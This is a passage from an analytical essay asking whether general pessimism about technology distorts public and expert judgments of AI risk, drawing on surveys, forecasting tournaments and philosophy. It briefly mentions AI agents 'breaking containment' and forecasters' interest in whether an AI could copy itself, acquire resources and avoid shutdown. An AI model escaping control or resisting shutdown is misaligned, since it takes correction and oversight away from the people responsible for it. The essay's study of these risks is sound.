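People also judge AI differently depending on what it is for. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that people tend to support AI that helps a person do a job, such as diagnosing illness, and to distrust AI that replaces human judgment or threatens civil liberties. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that Americans were most open to AI that translates for patients and least open to AI that decides on insurance claims. They were uncomfortable with the use of AI in diagnosis and treatment by two to one, but were divided on whether it would make patients healthier. A general mood about technology could still shift all these opinions a little in the same direction.

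### Jobs, trust and other explanations

Fear for jobs probably explains more of the worry in these surveys than anything else. It is widespread and more common in rich countries. GZERO Media's (2026) account of an international poll by the research company Public First also reports a growing gap between advanced economies and others, and lists job losses among the most common fears. Dessewffy suggests that continental Europeans are calmer because the wave of job losses that people attribute to AI has not reached them yet.

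However, expecting job losses is itself a judgment about AI, so a pessimistic mood could explain that expectation too. Earlier generations often expected machines to cause mass unemployment and were mostly wrong. But Europeans were less enthusiastic about science than Americans and are still less hostile to AI, which is evidence against mood as the main cause.

Data centres are another local grievance. In the Mandate survey, 63 percent of Americans said that one next door would be bad news, compared with roughly 20 to 30 percent in the European countries. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new ones in the United States, according to a poll reported by Political Wire. Someone may object to a data centre because of its noise or electricity use without thinking AI is dangerous. If they then tell a pollster that AI is bad for society, their answer may look like fear of technology.

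Distrust of companies and governments also matters, but its effect varies. Biały and colleagues argue that trust in an AI system depends partly on trust in the institution using it. Confidence in a medical AI, for example, may come from confidence in the health service. In the World Values Survey data, people who thought their institutions competent and honest were more favourable to AI in both the mixed and the secular countries. But in the model covering all 24 samples, unusually high confidence in the government was sometimes associated with a less favourable opinion of AI. This may be because some people see AI as an alternative to officials they distrust.

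State control of the media might help explain why 90 percent of Chinese respondents in Gallup's survey reported positive feelings. They may hear little criticism of AI, or may hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes. But 87 percent of Kenyans also reported positive feelings, and Kenya has a much freer press.

Fast economic growth, which may also make people keener on science, could explain attitudes to AI in both countries. It explains Egypt less well. The Egyptian economy has also grown faster than most Western ones, though with high inflation, but Egyptians' feelings about AI are mostly negative. Wealth alone does not make people wary of AI, since Singapore is one of the richest countries and 89 percent of its people reported positive feelings. None of these surveys tests the effect of growth directly.

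Gallup found that frequent users of AI trust it more and worry about it less, though 68 percent of Americans who use it daily are still worried. Diego-Rosell told Gault that nobody knows whether using AI reduces worry or worried people avoid using it. The worried countries may also use AI less than talk of a "paradox" suggests. In the Mandate survey, 37 percent of Britons and 47 percent of Americans used a chatbot every week, compared with 65 percent of Spaniards.

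The incidents of 2026 are an obvious reason for alarm. Gault mentions a constant stream of stories about groups of AI agents "breaking containment", as well as warnings from people inside AI companies that the technology could kill everyone. The incidents can't explain the rise in concern in 2023, but they may have contributed to the more negative answers in autumn 2026. However, the subjects on which Pew reports a sharp rise, schools and the environment, have little to do with escaped agents. A survey that asked the same people the same questions before and after an incident could measure its effect.

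Diego-Rosell also suggested that people in the United States, Egypt and Palestine may react badly to AI because they are already stressed or worried about other things. Johnson and Tversky studied this kind of incidental mood in the laboratory, and its possible effect here is the closest the Gallup results come to supporting the bias hypothesis. But Diego-Rosell added that the data can't separate such a mood from a response to AI. The three countries don't share a Western culture, and a mood caused by war or hardship would not be pessimism about technology. In Palestine, the hostility may be a direct response to AI, since Israel has used it to choose bombing targets in Gaza.

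### The tone of the news

The longest record of newspaper writing about AI does not support the idea that Western writers passed on pessimism about technology to the public through the news. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to rate how optimistic or pessimistic each paragraph was about the future of AI on a five-point scale, and averaged the ratings for each article.

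Optimistic articles about AI in the New York Times were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones throughout the thirty years. Both kinds increased after 2009 as the newspaper wrote more about AI. The Times is only one newspaper, and the raters agreed on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic just 70 percent of the time, but random disagreement would not create such a large and lasting majority.

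Some specific fears did grow. The share of AI articles that mentioned humans losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. That share started low. The three readers marked only 231 such mentions in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a mention even if only one reader saw it. Discussion of harm to jobs also became more common, but so did hopes for AI in medicine and education.

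Later studies of American news reached similar conclusions. In 2019 Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues reported that five large newspapers had discussed the benefits of AI more often than its risks, although they described the risks more specifically. A 2020 analysis by Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal, which used software to score the tone of news about AI, found no support for the common complaint that the media are biased against it. This research shows that Americans had read mostly hopeful news about AI for decades before they became worried. All of it predates ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the news became more negative in 2023, when public opinion did.

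## Does the pessimism reach expert assessments of AI?

AI experts are more hopeful about AI than the public is, and many of the people who first warned about losing control of it were technology enthusiasts. Both facts count against premise 4 as applied to experts. The best evidence for it comes from a forecasting tournament in which participants who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about nuclear war and disease.

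### The people who first warned about AI

One of the first warnings about losing control of AI came from someone who wanted it built quickly. The British mathematician I. J. Good opened a 1965 article with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He reasoned that a machine cleverer than any human could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

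The writers who made the warning well known after 2000 also favored new technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to promote using technology to improve human bodies and minds. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that any delay in developing the technology to settle space prevents a vast number of possible lives, though he concluded that preventing extinction matters more than speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible. He turned to safety after deciding that a superintelligence would not automatically be moral, and in a 2008 essay, *Raised in Technophilia*, he described growing up as a believer in technology. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent decades developing neural networks, the basis of modern AI, before warning of extinction in 2023.

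Some early critics worried about more than AI. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that machines might pursue purposes their makers did not really want. He had also warned trade unions about automation and refused to share his work with missile designers. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called on scientists to give up dangerous lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

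These are a few prominent people, and nobody seems to have surveyed the early critics of AI about other technologies. People who warn about AI also have a reason to stress how much they like other technology, because that makes them harder to dismiss. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky founded their organizations before they were known for warnings, so a general aversion to technology is a poor explanation of their views.

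These people do share a belief that technology could soon change almost everything, and that belief might itself be a bias. According to the writer James Barrat, Good decided in 1998 that "survival" in his famous sentence should read "extinction". He had reversed his view of whether the machine would be good for people but still expected it to determine their fate. If such people overestimate how much technology will change the world, their probabilities of utopia and of catastrophe are both too high. The hypothesis of pessimistic bias implies that only the probability of catastrophe is too high.

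### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared specialists with people who are good at forecasting in general. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or extinction risk as a whole. The others were *superforecasters*, most of whom had been in the most accurate 2 percent in earlier contests on geopolitical questions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants worked through four stages over four months, first forecasting alone and later arguing in teams that mixed specialists with superforecasters. They had incentives to predict accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's predictions.

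*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) lists each group's median estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological specialists | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI specialists | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| Specialists in extinction risk generally | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

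The AI specialists' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The median for specialists in nuclear and biological risks, who had no special knowledge of AI, was also about five times the superforecasters', so expertise in AI explains little of the gap. The specialists as a whole also thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as the superforecasters did.

If general pessimism affected the estimates, people who rated one risk high should have rated others high too. The tournament's organizers reported that estimates of different risks were highly correlated, and participants who gave higher probabilities for AI risks also gave higher ones, on average, for risks from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This is the result most favourable to premise 4 in any study of experts.

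It has other possible explanations, though. One is how people handle small probabilities. Someone who rarely gives a probability below 1 percent will look alarmed about any unlikely disaster. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment by the tournament's organizers in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the organizers asked the question. The estimates were much lower when people saw examples of the odds of rare events.

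The risks are also connected, because AI might help someone design a pathogen. People who expect very capable AI therefore have a reason to raise their estimates of both. The same correlation would appear if the less worried participants were the biased ones, underrating every danger out of general complacency.

Forecasts of natural disasters partly test whether specialists are pessimistic about everything. A generally pessimistic person should also give higher odds of extinction from asteroids and volcanoes, yet both specialists and superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes below 0.01 percent. That suggests the specialists' extra worry is about human inventions rather than risks in general. But scientists have long records of impacts and eruptions, so a forecaster's mood can affect these estimates much less.

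### Whether the worried forecasters were more accurate

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, so its organizers waited to see who would be right about nearer events. The outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions are now known. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group assigned to what AI achieved.

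| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The four errors are not independent, because all four outcomes depended on rapid improvement in large language models. A forecaster who failed to foresee that improvement would have been wrong about each of them.

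The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. A single attitude to new technology can't easily explain errors in opposite directions.

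The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple forecast of no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The correlations between short-term accuracy and concern about long-term risks were all close to zero. So far, the accuracy scores give little reason to trust the worried forecasters more or less than the calm ones.

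### Why they disagree

In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people with opposed views for eight weeks of discussion, and published the results in 2024. The concerned participants, all specialists, gave a median probability of 20 percent that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent.

The two sides looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated that learning the answer to even one of the most useful questions would close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between them.

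The two groups came much closer when asked about the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would do severe harm, such as a huge fall in population or in well-being, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. People who see a 30 percent chance of something so bad are not optimistic about technology. The groups disagreed mainly about how soon and how suddenly the world could change. The skeptics assumed that it usually changes slowly. Like pessimism, that is a general disposition, and it would make them too calm if AI turned out to be an exception.

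The study can't show how common each outlook is, because it had only 22 participants and the institute chose them for their disagreement. But if the participants were typical, the apparent pessimists and optimists disagree mostly about the pace of change.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest of the detailed surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, 68 percent thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median estimate of that chance was 5 percent, and the mean was 9 percent.

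Respondents often expressed both hope and fear about AI. Nearly half of those who expected more good than bad still gave extinction or something similar at least a 5 percent chance, and 59 percent of those who expected more bad than good gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance. A gloomy mood should raise the first probability and lower the second, so these answers fit better with a belief that AI will change everything, which should raise both.

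The trend over time is some evidence that pessimism has reached AI researchers. Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20 to 10 percent, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5 percent. But from 2022 to 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but researchers from the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's. Over roughly the same period, the American public became much more worried about AI. If the same mood had shaped both groups' views, those views should have moved in the same direction.

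AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave higher median probabilities of human extinction or disempowerment than those who took it in the West. This is the most direct test of Western pessimism among experts, and it goes against the hypothesis, which predicts that researchers educated in the West would be the most worried. Those educated in Asia also expected human-level AI sooner, which may explain their greater concern. The place of a first degree is only a rough guide to culture, because many of these researchers have presumably since moved to Western universities and companies.

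Only 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, and worried people may have been more likely to respond. But the invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. The stronger evidence against this bias is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a median 5 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment, which an influx of worried activists can't explain.

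The wording of questions is a bigger problem. Some researchers were asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance of existing, and their aggregate answer was 17 years away. Others were asked how likely it was to exist by particular years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. Since this small change in wording doubled the estimate, a modest effect of mood would be hard to find in these numbers.

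In 2025 Cian O'Donovan and colleagues published a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, just over half of whom thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. According to AI Impacts, the survey's response rate was only 4 percent.

The institute that ran the tournament now also surveys a standing panel of experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that it includes much-cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies. In spring 2026, panelists and members of the public judged AI's likely effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5 percent of experts, 69.8 percent of superforecasters and 42 percent of the public expected a positive effect.

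A few weeks later the panel estimated the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The superforecasters, who were the most favourable to AI, also gave the highest probability of a disaster of this size. If they had relied on the affect heuristic, their liking for AI should have led them to judge it safer. Experts and superforecasters seem able to judge a technology's risks separately from how much they like it, at least when they have to estimate the probability of a defined event.

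### Speed and harm

Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey also forecast that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics around 2050, about 20 years after it wrote a best-selling novel. Three years after the survey, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026).

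Both are among the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each. In late summer 2025, the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2040. In June 2026, the median of 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, although that question required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result.

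The panel's forecasts were not quite as far off as they look. Under the question's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, which can happen no sooner than two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only a 2 percent chance for 2027 for this reason, but 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. AI solved one of the problems in 2026 and helped to solve another, but neither proof can qualify before late 2028, so Mayland will be right about 2027. The AI Impacts question had no such rule, so the error in its forecasts is easier to interpret. But a median of 2050 still allows some chance of a much earlier date, and one surprise doesn't show that the whole distribution was wrong.

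Forecasters can underestimate how fast AI will improve without underestimating its harm. They may expect weak AI to do a great deal of damage, or they may be right that even very capable AI will do little. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed about the economic effects mostly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Disagreement about catastrophe may have similar sources.

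The panel's experts associate faster progress with greater risk. If progress by 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, the median expert gives a 2 percent chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, the figure is 10 percent. Suppose a forecaster accepts both numbers and treats these as the only two possibilities. If they give rapid progress a 25 percent chance, they should put the risk at 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2, or 4 percent. If faster results in mathematics and elsewhere persuade them to raise that chance to 75 percent, the risk becomes 8 percent, so correcting a mistake about speed would make them more concerned.

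Experts also expect large benefits from rapid AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 would be 500,000 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. A panel that disliked technology would be unlikely to forecast such large benefits, though these experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe could still be too high.

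### Do people date AI within their own lifetimes?

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used 95 published predictions of when machines would match human intelligence to compare the predicted dates with the predictors' life expectancies. They found that the dates did not cluster shortly before the predictors could expect to die. Critics have long suspected that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, which should produce such a cluster and lead older people to expect AI sooner.

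They found instead that more than a third of the predictions put AI roughly 15 to 25 years in the future, regardless of the decade in which people made them. Such a date is close enough to interest an audience but far enough away that the predictor will not soon look foolish. The 2023 AI Impacts survey fits this pattern, with respondents forecasting a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within 24 years. But the 2016 and 2022 surveys gave 45 and 37 years, so researchers as a group do not always choose a date in that range.

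The sample was not random, because Armstrong and Sotala could use only public predictions that someone had recorded. Their approach is still a good model for testing the bias hypothesis. They named one bias, worked out what pattern it should leave in the predictions, and checked for that pattern, which might well have been absent. People who call experts gloomy have seldom been as specific about the pattern they expect.

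### Who becomes an expert, and who pays them

The field of AI probably attracts optimists, but AI safety attracts people who are already worried. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit of AI safety leaders gave a median probability of 25 percent that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. That is five times the median for "extremely bad" outcomes among AI researchers overall. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms but do not expect human-level AI soon are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The attendees' median is therefore weak evidence of what experts as a whole believe.

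*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Grace and colleagues likewise found that researchers who had thought more about AI's risks gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability. It is hard to tell whether the arguments persuade people who study them, or whether only people who are already worried study them while those who find the idea absurd soon stop reading.

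Income can push experts toward either optimism or pessimism about AI. An engineer with shares in an AI company would lose a great deal by concluding that nobody should build its product. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Safety researchers depend on donors who think the danger is serious, and a company may also gain from talk of how frighteningly powerful its product is, because investors want powerful products.

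Funders might influence the surveys too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has given heavily to AI safety, helped pay for both the AI Impacts survey and the expert panel. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money was used to pay respondents, in order to reduce bias.

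If employers strongly influenced experts' estimates, estimates from people in industry should differ from those of people elsewhere. In the 2023 survey, industry and university researchers each gave a median probability of at least 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, though they asked mainly about progress and adoption rather than harm. University researchers are an imperfect comparison, because many consult for AI companies or hope to work for one.

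## What follows for AI if people tend to fear new technology

Suppose the first four premises are true: Westerners are pessimistic about technology, this pessimism distorts their judgments of risk, it made past warnings too pessimistic, and it now affects assessments of AI. The conclusion that people should revise those assessments towards optimism would then be partly right. A warning about AI would be weaker evidence of danger than the same warning from a less pessimistic society, so anyone who is worried only because others are should worry less. But the warning would not be evidence that AI is safe, and people with other reasons to worry might have little to revise.

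### The argument from past false alarms

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He argues that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a "moral panic", a contagious belief that it will destroy society or the world. He concedes that many technologies have had bad results and that a panic does not prove the concerns are unfounded, but he objects that panic inflates reasonable concerns until people can no longer deal with them sensibly.

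That October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argued that technology is the only lasting source of economic growth. He cited the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2 percent of its economic value and everyone else gets the rest. His main target was the Precautionary Principle, the idea that people should restrict a technology that may do serious harm even before they are sure it does. He said the principle "would have prevented virtually all progress" since the discovery of fire. He also argued that slowing AI would kill people whom AI could have saved.

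Grady and Castro's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* uses this history to divide panics about technology into four stages. In the first, few people know about a new tool. In the second, campaigners, threatened industries, politicians and journalists spread fears about it until only the most outrageous claims get attention. In the 1920s, for example, newspapers blamed jazz records for suicide and murder, and a Heidelberg physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. In the third stage, the public starts using the tool and finds the fears exaggerated, and in the fourth, the campaigners move on to something newer. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage in 2023 and advised governments to put off regulating it.

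The model has only one ending, so it can't help anyone in the second stage work out whether the fears are true. Leaded petrol went through much the same stages. Workers' deaths in 1924 caused alarm, but drivers got used to the petrol, and it went on harming children for half a century. Widespread acceptance shows that people like a product, but they can like one that is slowly harming them.

The argument does not depend on the model, though. Most new technologies have done more good than harm. When one first appears, nobody knows much about its long-term effects, so the record of earlier technologies is a reasonable guide. People were alarmed about many of the technologies that turned out well, so their alarm about AI is weak evidence that it is dangerous. Delay also postpones the benefits. People who want to slow AI down should therefore have to show why it is an exception.

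### Single cases and opposite biases

In a 2024 essay in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander responded to people who dismiss the dangers of AI because someone once feared something else that turned out to be harmless. He called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument because the latest example he had seen was about coffee. He replied that people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. To use the false alarms as a guide, one would have to show that they are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubted that anyone had done this or could.

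He argues that deciding which bias to correct for is as hard as deciding which list of examples to trust. One person can say that people tend to worry too much, and another can reply that people tend to ignore problems that are frightening to think about or expensive to fix.

A case's value as evidence also depends on how it was found. Suppose you think it equally likely that 30 percent or 70 percent of past warnings were false. If you draw one warning at random and it proves false, the higher figure becomes more likely, and your estimate of the chance that the next warning is false should rise from 50 to 58 percent. But if someone searched for a false warning to win an argument, you learn nothing from it, because they would have found one at either rate. Astral Codex Ten adds that even a case drawn at random would matter little compared with what people know about the particular danger.

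Alexander admits to having liked a similar argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. That shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it says almost nothing about whether superhuman AI is possible. (Coffee is not even a good example of a false alarm. Monarchs feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did organize in them before the revolutions in England and France.)

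This reply works well against a list of funny old newspaper cuttings, but less well against the claim that most technologies have turned out well, because that claim does not depend on picking cases. Alexander considers it only briefly, because people use the same argument about overpopulation and other fears that have little to do with technology.

### Good on average

The journalist Matthew Yglesias, writing about the manifesto in his newsletter, Slow Boring, agrees that technology has probably done more than anything else to improve human life. He also accepts part of the bias hypothesis, since he thinks Western societies went wrong in the 1970s by regulating nuclear power so heavily that it became uneconomic. But he denies that every new technology is therefore good, arguing that "you can't answer specific questions at such a high level of generality". Drug makers have become much more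 productive at making fentanyl, for example, which most people in San Francisco do not welcome. He also considers the invention of cigarettes a disaster, although learning to dry herbs and make matches was useful.

Suppose that 99 technologies each bring a benefit of 1 and one does damage of 50. Together they have a net benefit of 49, so technology has been good on the whole, but stopping the harmful one would raise the total to 99. Precautions that caught it would be worth having as long as they wrongly stopped fewer than 50 of the others. Andreessen expects precaution to stop almost everything, and if he is right, having no precautions would be better in this example. The disagreement is therefore about how well people can tell harmful technologies from harmless ones in advance, which the average benefit of technology doesn't show.

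The size of the worst case also matters. If the one harmful technology did damage of 200, the hundred together would be worth −101. If it came last, people could have pointed to 99 beneficial technologies before it.

One of Yglesias's readers objected that techno-optimists believe activists and officials should not be trusted to decide which technologies to allow, not that all technology is good. That position is more defensible, but it is about who should decide, so someone could hold it and still think AI is extremely dangerous.

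### Which past cases resemble AI?

A *reference class* is the group of past cases used to predict a new one. Elmore (2023), in *The "technology" bucket error*, argues that "technology" is too mixed a group to be a useful reference class. It includes ploughs, hair clips, computer viruses and glucose monitors, which have little in common except that people made them using knowledge. Elmore, who advocates a pause in AI development, rejects the assumption that technology is bad as firmly as the assumption that it is good. Elmore also says that enthusiasts tend to leave nuclear and chemical weapons out of the record, although weapons are technology too.

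What past fears suggest about AI depends heavily on which earlier technologies one compares it with. People who predicted that new media would ruin the young were mostly wrong, but people who warned about industrial poisons were often right. AI systems talk to children, replace workers and can help someone attack a computer network, so one could reasonably compare them with comic books, power looms or weapons.

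Elmore suggests that AI could just as accurately be called a weapon or, once it is generally intelligent, an alien mind. But calling AI a weapon assumes much of what Elmore needs to prove, and there is no record of past encounters with alien minds. Narrowing the class excludes many cases that are unlike AI, but leaves few or none to draw on. Elmore would use narrow classes for narrow questions, such as predicting an AI model's abilities from those of earlier models. For other questions, Elmore would reason about how AI in particular might cause harm.

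In the comments on Elmore's essay, Matthew Barnett mostly agreed but defended "technological progress is good" as a general rule. It could work like the rule that lying is bad, which most people follow while accepting that a lie is sometimes justified. That rule is useful because it reminds them to ask for strong evidence before making an exception. Barnett also thinks that many people, perhaps most, are biased against new technologies while happily using those of ten years earlier, and guesses that this bias affects how they see AI.

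This is a sound starting point for estimating probabilities. Someone who knew only that a technology was new should expect it to do more good than harm. But much of the dispute over AI is about whether it will depart from that usual outcome. Another commenter, Julian Hazell, pointed out that someone who sees a 90 percent chance of wonderful results and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe can accept that technology is generally good and still find the risk far too high, especially since a catastrophe might be irreversible.

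Barnett did not really disagree, replying that the existential risk from AI was "way too high" and supporting careful regulation. But Barnett still thought AI would probably be good and might be the best technology ever. Many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 held much the same view, which is consistent with technology usually being good.

In the a16z essay, Andreessen asks people who fear extinction from AI what hypothesis they are testing, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was near. These are fair questions, and some people have tried to answer them. In 2023, for example, worried and skeptical forecasters met and looked for findings that would change their minds.

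Andreessen also argues that a machine can't want to kill anyone because it is not alive. This argument is weak because machines don't have to be alive to pursue purposes their makers did not intend, which was Norbert Wiener's old worry. But it is at least about AI itself, so evidence about AI could show whether it is right.

### Does the cause of a belief bear on its truth?

The bias hypothesis explains why people believe that AI is dangerous, but treating that explanation as enough to show that the belief is false would be the *genetic fallacy*. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene, which experiments later confirmed, came to him in a dream. *The Genetic Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses this case to argue that an idea's origin stops mattering once there is enough direct evidence. When there is less evidence, the origin does matter, as when people trust an expert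 or distrust a salesman. Yudkowsky advises readers to give technical arguments priority and to be wary of accusations about motive when they already dislike the belief being criticized.

Andreessen writes that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", but later in the essay he says that professional AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers" and likens their movement to a cult. His own motives are open to the same suspicion because, as Fortune (2023) noted, AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in. Such suspicions are a reason to discount either side's unsupported claims, but they don't otherwise help anyone estimate how dangerous AI is.

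Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) explains when the origin of a belief is evidence about its truth. A belief produced by a reliable process, such as looking at a cat from a few feet away in daylight, is probably true. An unreliable process does not make a belief probably false. For example, a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, gives no good reason to believe its answers, but about half of them are right. Only an *anti-reliable* process, one that usually leads to false beliefs, is evidence against a belief. Klement thinks such processes are rare, and gives the example of teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe.

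If people feared AI purely because of their mood, others should return to whatever they would have believed without that fear. For many kinds of disaster, that would be a low probability, because such disasters are rare. Discovering that mood caused the fear would not be further evidence that AI is safe.

It is harder to say what the worried people themselves should do. In *Irrelevant Influences*, the philosopher Vavova (2016) imagines an experiment in which you watch a short video and then read data about whether pets help chronically ill old people. The data convince you. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that made them read the data that way, and that they can't say which half you were in. You can't reasonably reply that you escaped the cues because the data were convincing, since the cues would have made you find them convincing.

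Vavova's principle is that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it does not rely on the belief itself or on the arguments that led you to it. The mere possibility of an influence is not enough. The experimenters might also have seen hidden cues at some time, but unlike you, they have no particular reason to think so.

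This principle helps the bias hypothesis in one way. If there were good evidence that mood had affected how people judge arguments about AI, they could not dismiss that evidence by saying the arguments seem strong to them. They would need a check that their mood could not influence, such as their record on other forecasts, the result of an experiment, or the opinion of someone who does not share it.

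But under this principle, someone who alleges bias must show more than that pessimism is common. According to Vavova, how much a person should revise their view depends on how strong the evidence of influence is and how large the influence was, and people generally can't correct for an influence without knowing how it affected them. In laboratory studies, mood often has only a small effect on judgments of risk, so the right correction may be small too. A person should set their fear of AI aside altogether only if they would have feared it equally whatever the facts about it.

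Vavova's main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard and later noticed that each university's graduates tended to take its side in a dispute about meaning, although both groups knew the same arguments. AI researchers are in a somewhat similar position, because those educated in Asia are more worried about AI than those educated in the West. Unless the two groups have seen different evidence, both have some reason to be less confident, though the difference does not show which group is wrong.

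In many cases people can't tell whether an influence has misled them. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases" and argues that they give a person reason to investigate a belief further without giving it up. Because the evidence for premise 4 is so uncertain, most experts who worry about AI are probably in a gray case, as are most who don't.

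### How much a warning is worth

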